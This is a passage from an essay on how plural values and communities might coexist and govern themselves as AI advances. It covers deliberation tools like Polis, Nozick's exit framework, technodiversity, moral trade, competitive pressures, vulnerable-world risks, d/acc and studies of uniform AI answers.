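At most about 2,000 people joined the Uber conversation, in a country of about 23 million. The problem is self-selection rather than the small number, since a random sample of 1,000 can represent a population well. People who volunteer for an online consultation have spare time, care about the subject and are comfortable with the technology. Polis can give a minority view more weight only if someone who holds it takes part.

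Tang's later work in Taiwan dealt with this directly. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers inviting people to discuss online fraud, and chose about 450 of those who answered to form a group that resembled the population. The participants talked in small video calls and strongly supported making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Parliament passed a law doing this within months. This method represents the population better than an open invitation, though it still leaves out people who ignore text messages from the government.

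AI makes open consultations riskier, because one person can now run thousands of convincing fake participants. Each could vote in Polis or send a dollar to that person's favourite project. Strict identity checks are the obvious defence, but they might frighten away the dissidents and migrants whose views a pluralist most wants to hear.

A related worry is surveillance, because rewarding agreement across groups requires somebody to know who belongs to which group. Weyl accepts that nobody should hold a complete map of society's relationships, and thinks cryptography and local computation can mostly avoid the need for one. He also fears that the rules may become too complicated for the public to accept as legitimate. Polis hides its mathematics behind a very simple screen. But losers tend to accept an election because they can understand the count, and few people could check for themselves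 how Polis sorts people into opinion groups.

### Keeping pace with AI

Like other forms of public participation, these tools may be too slow for AI. The vote on Uber alone took longer than the US government's eighteen-day restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Speed matters less for rules that should outlast any one model, such as who is liable for harm or when an outside auditor may stop a release. AI can also shorten the slowest steps. Weyl and colleagues cite Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses AI to collect citizens' comments continuously and turn them into policy proposals. This saves weeks of reading but gives considerable influence to whoever controls the software that summarises the comments.

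In 2026, Weyl and colleagues proposed a larger remedy, which is to spend much more on institutions. They observe that preparing society for AI receives only a tiny fraction of the money spent on making AI more capable, and they name about a dozen areas for investment. Several would directly support the tools of Plurality. For instance, they want "personhood credentials" that would let people prove they are unique human beings without revealing who they are. People might also gain access to a system when two friends who are already trusted there vouch for them. On social media, labels could show which communities find a post unifying and which find it divisive.

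To organise the work, they also propose that governments, laboratories and public-interest groups lend one another staff, and that funders promise in advance to buy systems that do not exist yet, as the US government did with Covid vaccines. They point to earlier successes, including the reforms that helped Americans govern industrial capitalism around 1900 and the international financial system that 44 countries designed at Bretton Woods in 1944.

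The diagnosis is convincing, but the proposal has no budget and does not say which of the areas should come first. The precedents are less reassuring than they seem, because the American reforms took decades and Bretton Woods followed a depression and two world wars. If AI advances as fast as Weyl and colleagues assume, societies may not have decades, and waiting for a catastrophe to create the political will would be a bad alternative. Two of the three proposers work for Microsoft, which profits from the technology they want society to absorb. That doesn't make them wrong, but it may help explain why they say so little about slowing the technology down.

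In recent work on "civic AI", Tang proposes changing the AI systems themselves. Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, call their proposal the "6-Pack of Care". It draws on the ethics of care, a branch of philosophy that starts from people's relationships and needs. A civic AI would serve one community, such as a school district or a river valley. The community's members would decide what counts as good service, test the system against their own standards and correct it when it fails. Tang compares such systems to *kami*, the local spirits of Japanese tradition, because each would belong to a place and have no goal of expanding or of outlasting its usefulness. Where two communities disagree, their systems would look for terms that both could accept.

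This approach gives weight to local knowledge, and a system that has narrow duties and isn't designed to grow is less likely to dominate anyone. But so far it is mostly a design and has not been tested in a large trial. A bounded system may also lose users to a general one that does more for them. Unless the community runs its own model on its own computers, the company that supplies the model can change it, raise the price or withdraw it, regardless of what the members have decided.

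## Whether many value systems can share a technological future and last

Weyl and Tang's tools help groups that disagree to settle particular matters, such as the rules for taxis, but some disagreements are never settled this way because the parties want to live differently. Devout farmers, people who hope to copy their minds into computers and people who refuse all new technology might have to live beside one another for centuries. Proposals for how they could do so include letting people move freely between communities, letting cultures develop different technologies, and having groups trade until each gets most of what it values.

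### Communities that people can leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Henry Ford living in the same ideal society. He finds it incredible that one kind of community could be best for all of them. His own utopia is therefore only a framework in which people may found or leave communities of any kind, but nobody may force a way of life on others.

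Nozick thinks the framework would be useful even if one society were best for everyone, because people are too complicated for anyone to design that society in advance. Under the framework, people try communities out, leave the bad ones and copy the good ones.

A community may limit its members' freedom, for example by banning books, restricting sexual behaviour or making everyone share their income equally, and it does not have to let them opt out and stay. Nozick would not let a nation do this, but he thinks a small community is different because its members cannot avoid one another and may own their land jointly. Members' freedom then depends almost entirely on being able to leave.

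Nozick admits that leaving a community can be hard because moving costs money, people may not know what other communities are like, and some communities will try to keep them ignorant. He also accepts that "leave if you don't like it" is a poor answer to someone who has spent a lifetime in a place that then changes its rules. He suggests that newcomers sign a contract promising them compensation for such changes. That would help only with changes they foresaw, so a contract signed in 1990 would probably not cover the introduction of AI managers.

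Somebody also has to enforce the right to leave. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which would stop communities from invading one another and settle disputes they cannot resolve peacefully. It would face difficult cases, such as a doctor who wants to leave a community that paid for her training in return for her promise to work there. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that even a minimal state could do this job neutrally. Its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus, such as a monastery that grows only its own food, and it would have to decide what the right to leave requires.

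Children are the hardest case because they never chose their community. Nozick says someone must make sure they know about the alternatives, but a strict community may think this knowledge would harm them. He leaves the problem open, but courts have had to decide real cases. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which protected the community but made it harder for the children to live anywhere else.

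Advanced technology could make this much worse. In the thought experiment behind the framework, Nozick forbids the creator of an imaginary world from giving its inhabitants an overriding wish to live there, because they would then stay even as "abject slaves". Genetic engineering, or an AI tutor that shapes a child from birth, might let a real community instil a similar wish, so that its members could leave but would never want to. Nozick favoured a "genetic supermarket" in which parents choose their children's traits within moral limits. Under his framework, someone would have to set those limits, which would give the central authority much more to do than guard borders.

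### Different technologies for different cultures

Nozick's communities could all use the same technology. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, thinks this would leave out an important kind of diversity. He contrasts the claim that technology is universal, an extension of human memory and bodily organs, with the claim that it always depends on a particular culture's picture of the world. Hui builds on the second and uses "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture's technical work joins its view of the universe to its morality. He wants technology to branch into several futures, an aim he later called technodiversity.

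A power company might use software to get as much electricity as possible from a river. Translating the software's menus into Māori would adapt the same technology for local use. People who regard the river as an ancestor might build a different system that first works out how much water the river needs and then generates electricity from the rest, or they might decide not to build a dam.

Both systems could run on the same chips and use the same equations, so it isn't obvious that they are different technologies. Hui can accept that physics is the same everywhere. His thesis is most convincing about what people choose to build and what they expect from it, and much less convincing about components such as transistors, which may have only a few good designs.

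Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, applies the idea to Kurzweil's singularity. He considers it the cosmotechnics of Silicon Valley, which presents one group's hopes as a law of nature and encourages everyone else to wait for the result. He also thinks the prediction is becoming self-fulfilling, because it guides what people invest in and build. This is a useful warning against calling the singularity "inevitable", though a forecast can come from one group and still be correct.

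Hui doubts that anyone could restore indigenous ways of life as they were, since modern technology has already transformed them, and he is not asking for a return to the past. In a notice for one of his talks, CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow, presents technodiversity as an alternative to both speeding technology up and slowing it down.

A culture that wants its own AI still needs chips, data and money. ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity*, a notice from a research institute, observes that several "counter-colonial" AI projects have run into material limits while a few companies dominate the field. Conquest is a more serious danger, as Hui's own history shows. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant praised China and Japan for restricting contact with Europeans, but in the following century Western powers used their superior technology to force both countries open. A culture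 on a different technological path is safe only if others cannot use their technology to conquer it, or choose not to.

### Gains from trade

Groups with different values often care about different things, so they can trade, each giving up what it values less. Suppose two groups have equal claims to the Earth and the asteroids. The Stewards mainly want to preserve the Earth's wild places, and put 80% of their total value on the Earth and 20% on the asteroids. The Builders want room for vast numbers of digital minds, and put 10% on the Earth and 90% on the asteroids. The table shows what percentage of its total value each group would get.

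| Outcome | Stewards | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets half of both places | 50 | 50 |
| War with even odds, which destroys 30% of everything | 35 | 35 |
| Stewards get the Earth, Builders get the asteroids | 80 | 90 |

Both groups prefer the trade to equal shares and to war. Neither has to respect the other's values or even understand them.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) shows that people can make such bargains over purely moral goals. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for it. In another, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000, she to a campaign for gun rights and he to one for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

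The second trade can work even if each donor thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then values the two campaign gifts together the same as $500 for their own side. Each should accept the trade if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

But moral trade is still rare. Ord's main practical examples involve votes. In the US elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades.

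Trust is a large part of the difficulty. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, but neither of them can be sure he would not have given it up anyway. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. It could become dangerous between powerful groups, because a group can profit by threatening to do something it would not otherwise do. The Builders might announce plans to pave over the last rainforest, even though they have no use for it, and ask the Stewards to pay them not to. If threats like this succeed, the Stewards could end up worse off than if they had never been willing to bargain.

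Eric Drexler, who described AI as a collection of services, adds an argument based on abundance. In a 2018 talk, he called a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would gain so much that fighting over shares would make little sense. The term builds on the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

His reasoning is easiest to see if every doubling of a group's resources is worth the same to it. Suppose two groups have 50 units each, and either could try to seize everything but would end up with 25 if it failed. With no growth ahead, winning doubles a group's resources and losing halves them, so the attempt is worthwhile at any chance above 50%. If peaceful cooperation would instead multiply the total a thousandfold, an equal share would be about ten doublings above the present level. Taking everything would add only one more, and failing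 would still leave the group with 25 units, so it should attack only if its chance of winning is above about 92%.

This doesn't work for a group that values every extra unit as much as the last. Such a group should still attack at about a 50% chance of winning, however large the total becomes. Bostrom worried that an AI might have such values, and some human moral views are similar in structure, since a million happy lives may seem a thousand times as good as a thousand. Abundance would satisfy people who want a comfortable home and a thriving culture long before it satisfied anyone who wants to fill the galaxy. Groups that value every unit equally can still trade when they want different things, as the Builders do.

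### Competition between ways of life

All three designs assume that a group can keep its values if others leave it alone. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition might slowly remove whatever doesn't help a group grow. Humour, music, friendship and play take time and resources. They may have helped our ancestors attract partners or show they were healthy, but digital minds that did nothing but work might copy themselves faster. At the extreme, a highly productive civilisation might contain nobody who enjoys anything.

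The speed of this process depends heavily on growth rates. If one community saves everything and grows by 5% a year, while an equally large neighbour spends some of its income on festivals and grows by 4.5%, the first will be 1.6 times as large after a century and about 118 times as large after a thousand years. If the two instead grow by 100% and 90% a month, the first will be 118 times as large in under eight years.

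A community can become comparatively small without disappearing. The community with the festivals has also grown, and it can last as long as others respect its property. It is in danger when the larger community can outbid it for something scarce, such as land or energy, or can take what it has. Patient groups can also save now and celebrate later, but if they put off their festivals for three hundred years, they may forget why they wanted them.

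*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a different kind of loss, that of people's influence within their own societies. Rulers need soldiers and officials, firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI can fill all these roles better and more cheaply, people gradually lose the ability to insist on anything, even if no AI rebels and no human seizes power. Each loss also makes the others harder to resist. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrain those companies.

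On this account, a thousand separate communities could all lose control of their futures in the same way. Owning the AI systems would help, because people could tell them to look after human interests, but ownership depends on laws, and laws depend on governments that might need their citizens less and less. Kulveit and his co-authors identify a real weakness, though they don't establish how quickly it would matter or whether good AI advisers would help people notice it in time.

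People usually answer both worries by proposing binding rules. A factory that shortens its working day may lose customers to rivals, but a law that shortens the day for every factory removes much of that disadvantage. Communities could similarly agree to limit how fast digital minds copy themselves, or to reserve certain offices for people. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution. A strong enough treaty could create a singleton, so he and treaty advocates may mostly disagree about how much else it should control.

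International rules sometimes work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out brought little advantage. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. But industry found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that limits its use of AI might give up much of its growth.

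Faster growth also leaves less time to catch cheats. A community that secretly breaks the rules to grow by 5% a year instead of 4.5% gains very little in a decade. One that grows by 100% a month while everyone else keeps to 90% will be almost twice as large as its neighbours within a year.

### Cheap ways to destroy

Free communities can also harm outsiders. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where physics is slightly different and anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Governments in that world could not rely on deterrence, because someone would want to use such a weapon.

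He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that almost certainly destroys the civilisation that finds it. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, such destruction will eventually become almost certain unless people leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people have a very wide range of motives. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains such a ball.

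As with deadly viruses, each additional holder adds to the risk, and a cheap weapon could have many holders. Suppose one person in 100 million would use such a weapon each year. If a thousand people can make one, there will be an attempt about once every hundred thousand years, but if a billion can, there will be about ten a year. Bostrom considers far more intensive policing and global governance as remedies, and in the extreme case surveillance of everyone at all times. Nozick's communities could hardly keep their independence under such a system, because outsiders couldn't tell a sealed religious settlement from a sealed weapons laboratory.

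In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that do not put one group in charge. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software and Community Notes.

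Defence of this kind can protect people without anyone watching them. If each person with an airborne virus infects three others, an outbreak shrinks once ventilation, masks and testing cut transmission by more than two-thirds. That is true whether the virus came from a terrorist, an accident or a bat. These measures also protect communities that do not trust one another.

The weakness is that nobody can promise a defence against every weapon. Better ventilation would be useless against a bomb made from glass and a battery. Buterin seems to recognise this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he first proposes making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would consider a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would switch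 on either all the chips or none of them. Even a leading advocate of decentralisation therefore thinks a single global control may be needed in an emergency. His design is still much narrower than universal surveillance, because the three bodies could stop the chips but not decide what anybody used them for.

### Models that give everyone the same answers

Groups might also lose their differences without conflict if everyone asks the same few AI models for advice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, measured how well those models reflect the variety of human preferences.

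The survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most of the requests, the answers varied along one of two scales that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

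People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 leading AI models. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

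The comparison has some weaknesses. The participants chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote their own, which an AI judge that was 80% to 91% accurate then classified. The main analysis also leaves out cases in which people preferred an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, although a supplementary analysis includes them. These choices may affect the exact 41% figure, but they probably do not explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

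Other work has found that models also give similar answers to creative prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver.

AI systems can give uniform answers without making their users alike, since someone can read a secular reply and stay devout. The evidence on users is more limited. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote better stories on average, but their stories were more alike. In a 2025 experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants towards American styles. Both studies covered short periods of writing with AI's help, and nobody has shown that years of using these systems changes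 what people value.

Companies could make the answers more varied fairly cheaply. Models usually produce each candidate answer independently, so a set of four tends to contain four versions of the same view. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. Training methods learned people's differing preferences much better from these sets than from sets combining the independent answers of 21 models. The team used the method to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

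The models evidently contain information about other values but do not express them by default, which makes the problem easier to fix than if that information were missing. But a company would still decide which differences to represent and when to show them, which falls well short of what Hui wants. A Catholic in Brazil and an atheist in France might get very different answers from a model that neither of them helped design.

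### If the best futures are rare

A world could keep all its variety and still turn out badly. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, some co-written, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people worry too little about this. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but, if it survives, will achieve only 10% of the value it could. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the maximum. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

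MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse doubt that people will reach a nearly ideal future by default, because many things may have to go right together. If a future's value were the product of ten factors, such as how society treats digital minds and how it uses distant resources, getting each 80% right would give only about 11% of the possible value. Past societies were often confident while making terrible moral mistakes such as slavery, and ours may be making others.

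One argument against divided control is that if only one use of the universe is close to best, a world split among a hundred value systems might devote only 1% of its resources to that use. The argument depends on controversial assumptions, especially that some values are correct and that losses multiply instead of adding up. Dividing the universe would look much less wasteful to someone who thinks variety is itself a large part of what makes a future good.

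Even if the assumptions hold, a single ruler is a poor solution, because the ruler would probably have the wrong values. If one value system in twenty is right and power goes to one at random, the chance that the right one rules is 5%. If twenty randomly chosen groups share power, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is right. That group would start with a small share of the resources but could trade for more. Suppose most people care only about the solar system. A small group that cares about distant galaxies could trade its share of the solar system for almost everything else, and everyone would be content.

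MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously, but trade could fail here for the same reasons as with the Stewards and the Builders. Threats could destroy much of the gain, and two groups that want the same galaxies cannot both have them. The group with the right values might also be missing from the bargain, which is more likely as power becomes more concentrated.

The other reply is to keep looking for better values. People have changed their minds about slavery and women's rights, partly because they could argue and see other societies live differently. But moral inquiry takes time, and MacAskill warns that early decisions about AI or space settlement might fix one set of values for a very long time. A temporary agreement not to divide up distant resources would keep more possibilities open, provided nobody could secretly break it.

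### How much common authority each design needs

Every design needs some power above the separate groups. The table lists the minimum each seems to need, first without the threats and then with them.

| Design | What it needs to work at all | What the threats add |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Protection from invasion, a right to leave, and some knowledge of the outside world for every child | Limits on designing people who will never want to leave |
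| Technodiversity | Protection from conquest, and a right to refuse other people's technology | Access to chips and models that a rival cannot cut off |
| Trade between value systems | Enforcement of agreements, and a ban on profiting from threats | Security for groups that grow more slowly than their neighbours |

All three would also need some inspection of any technology that could kill large numbers of outsiders. If defences improve as Buterin hopes, inspectors might need to check only a few laboratories and data centres. If they don't, inspectors might have to enter every community, which would leave little of the independence the designs were meant to protect.

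These functions could be divided instead of all belonging to one world government. A court could hear disputes about leaving, a treaty body could inspect laboratories, and groups could enforce most trades by refusing to deal with cheats. Separate bodies with narrow powers would be harder for one faction to capture. They would also be slower, and a group that grows very fast might overpower them one at a time.

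The inspectors and courts must be strong enough to restrain the most powerful group, which could also make them strong enough to dominate everyone else. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* mentions this problem and leaves it to the literature on federations and checks and balances. That literature is mostly about governments of people who can refuse orders, so it offers less guidance for an authority whose inspectors and police are AI systems.
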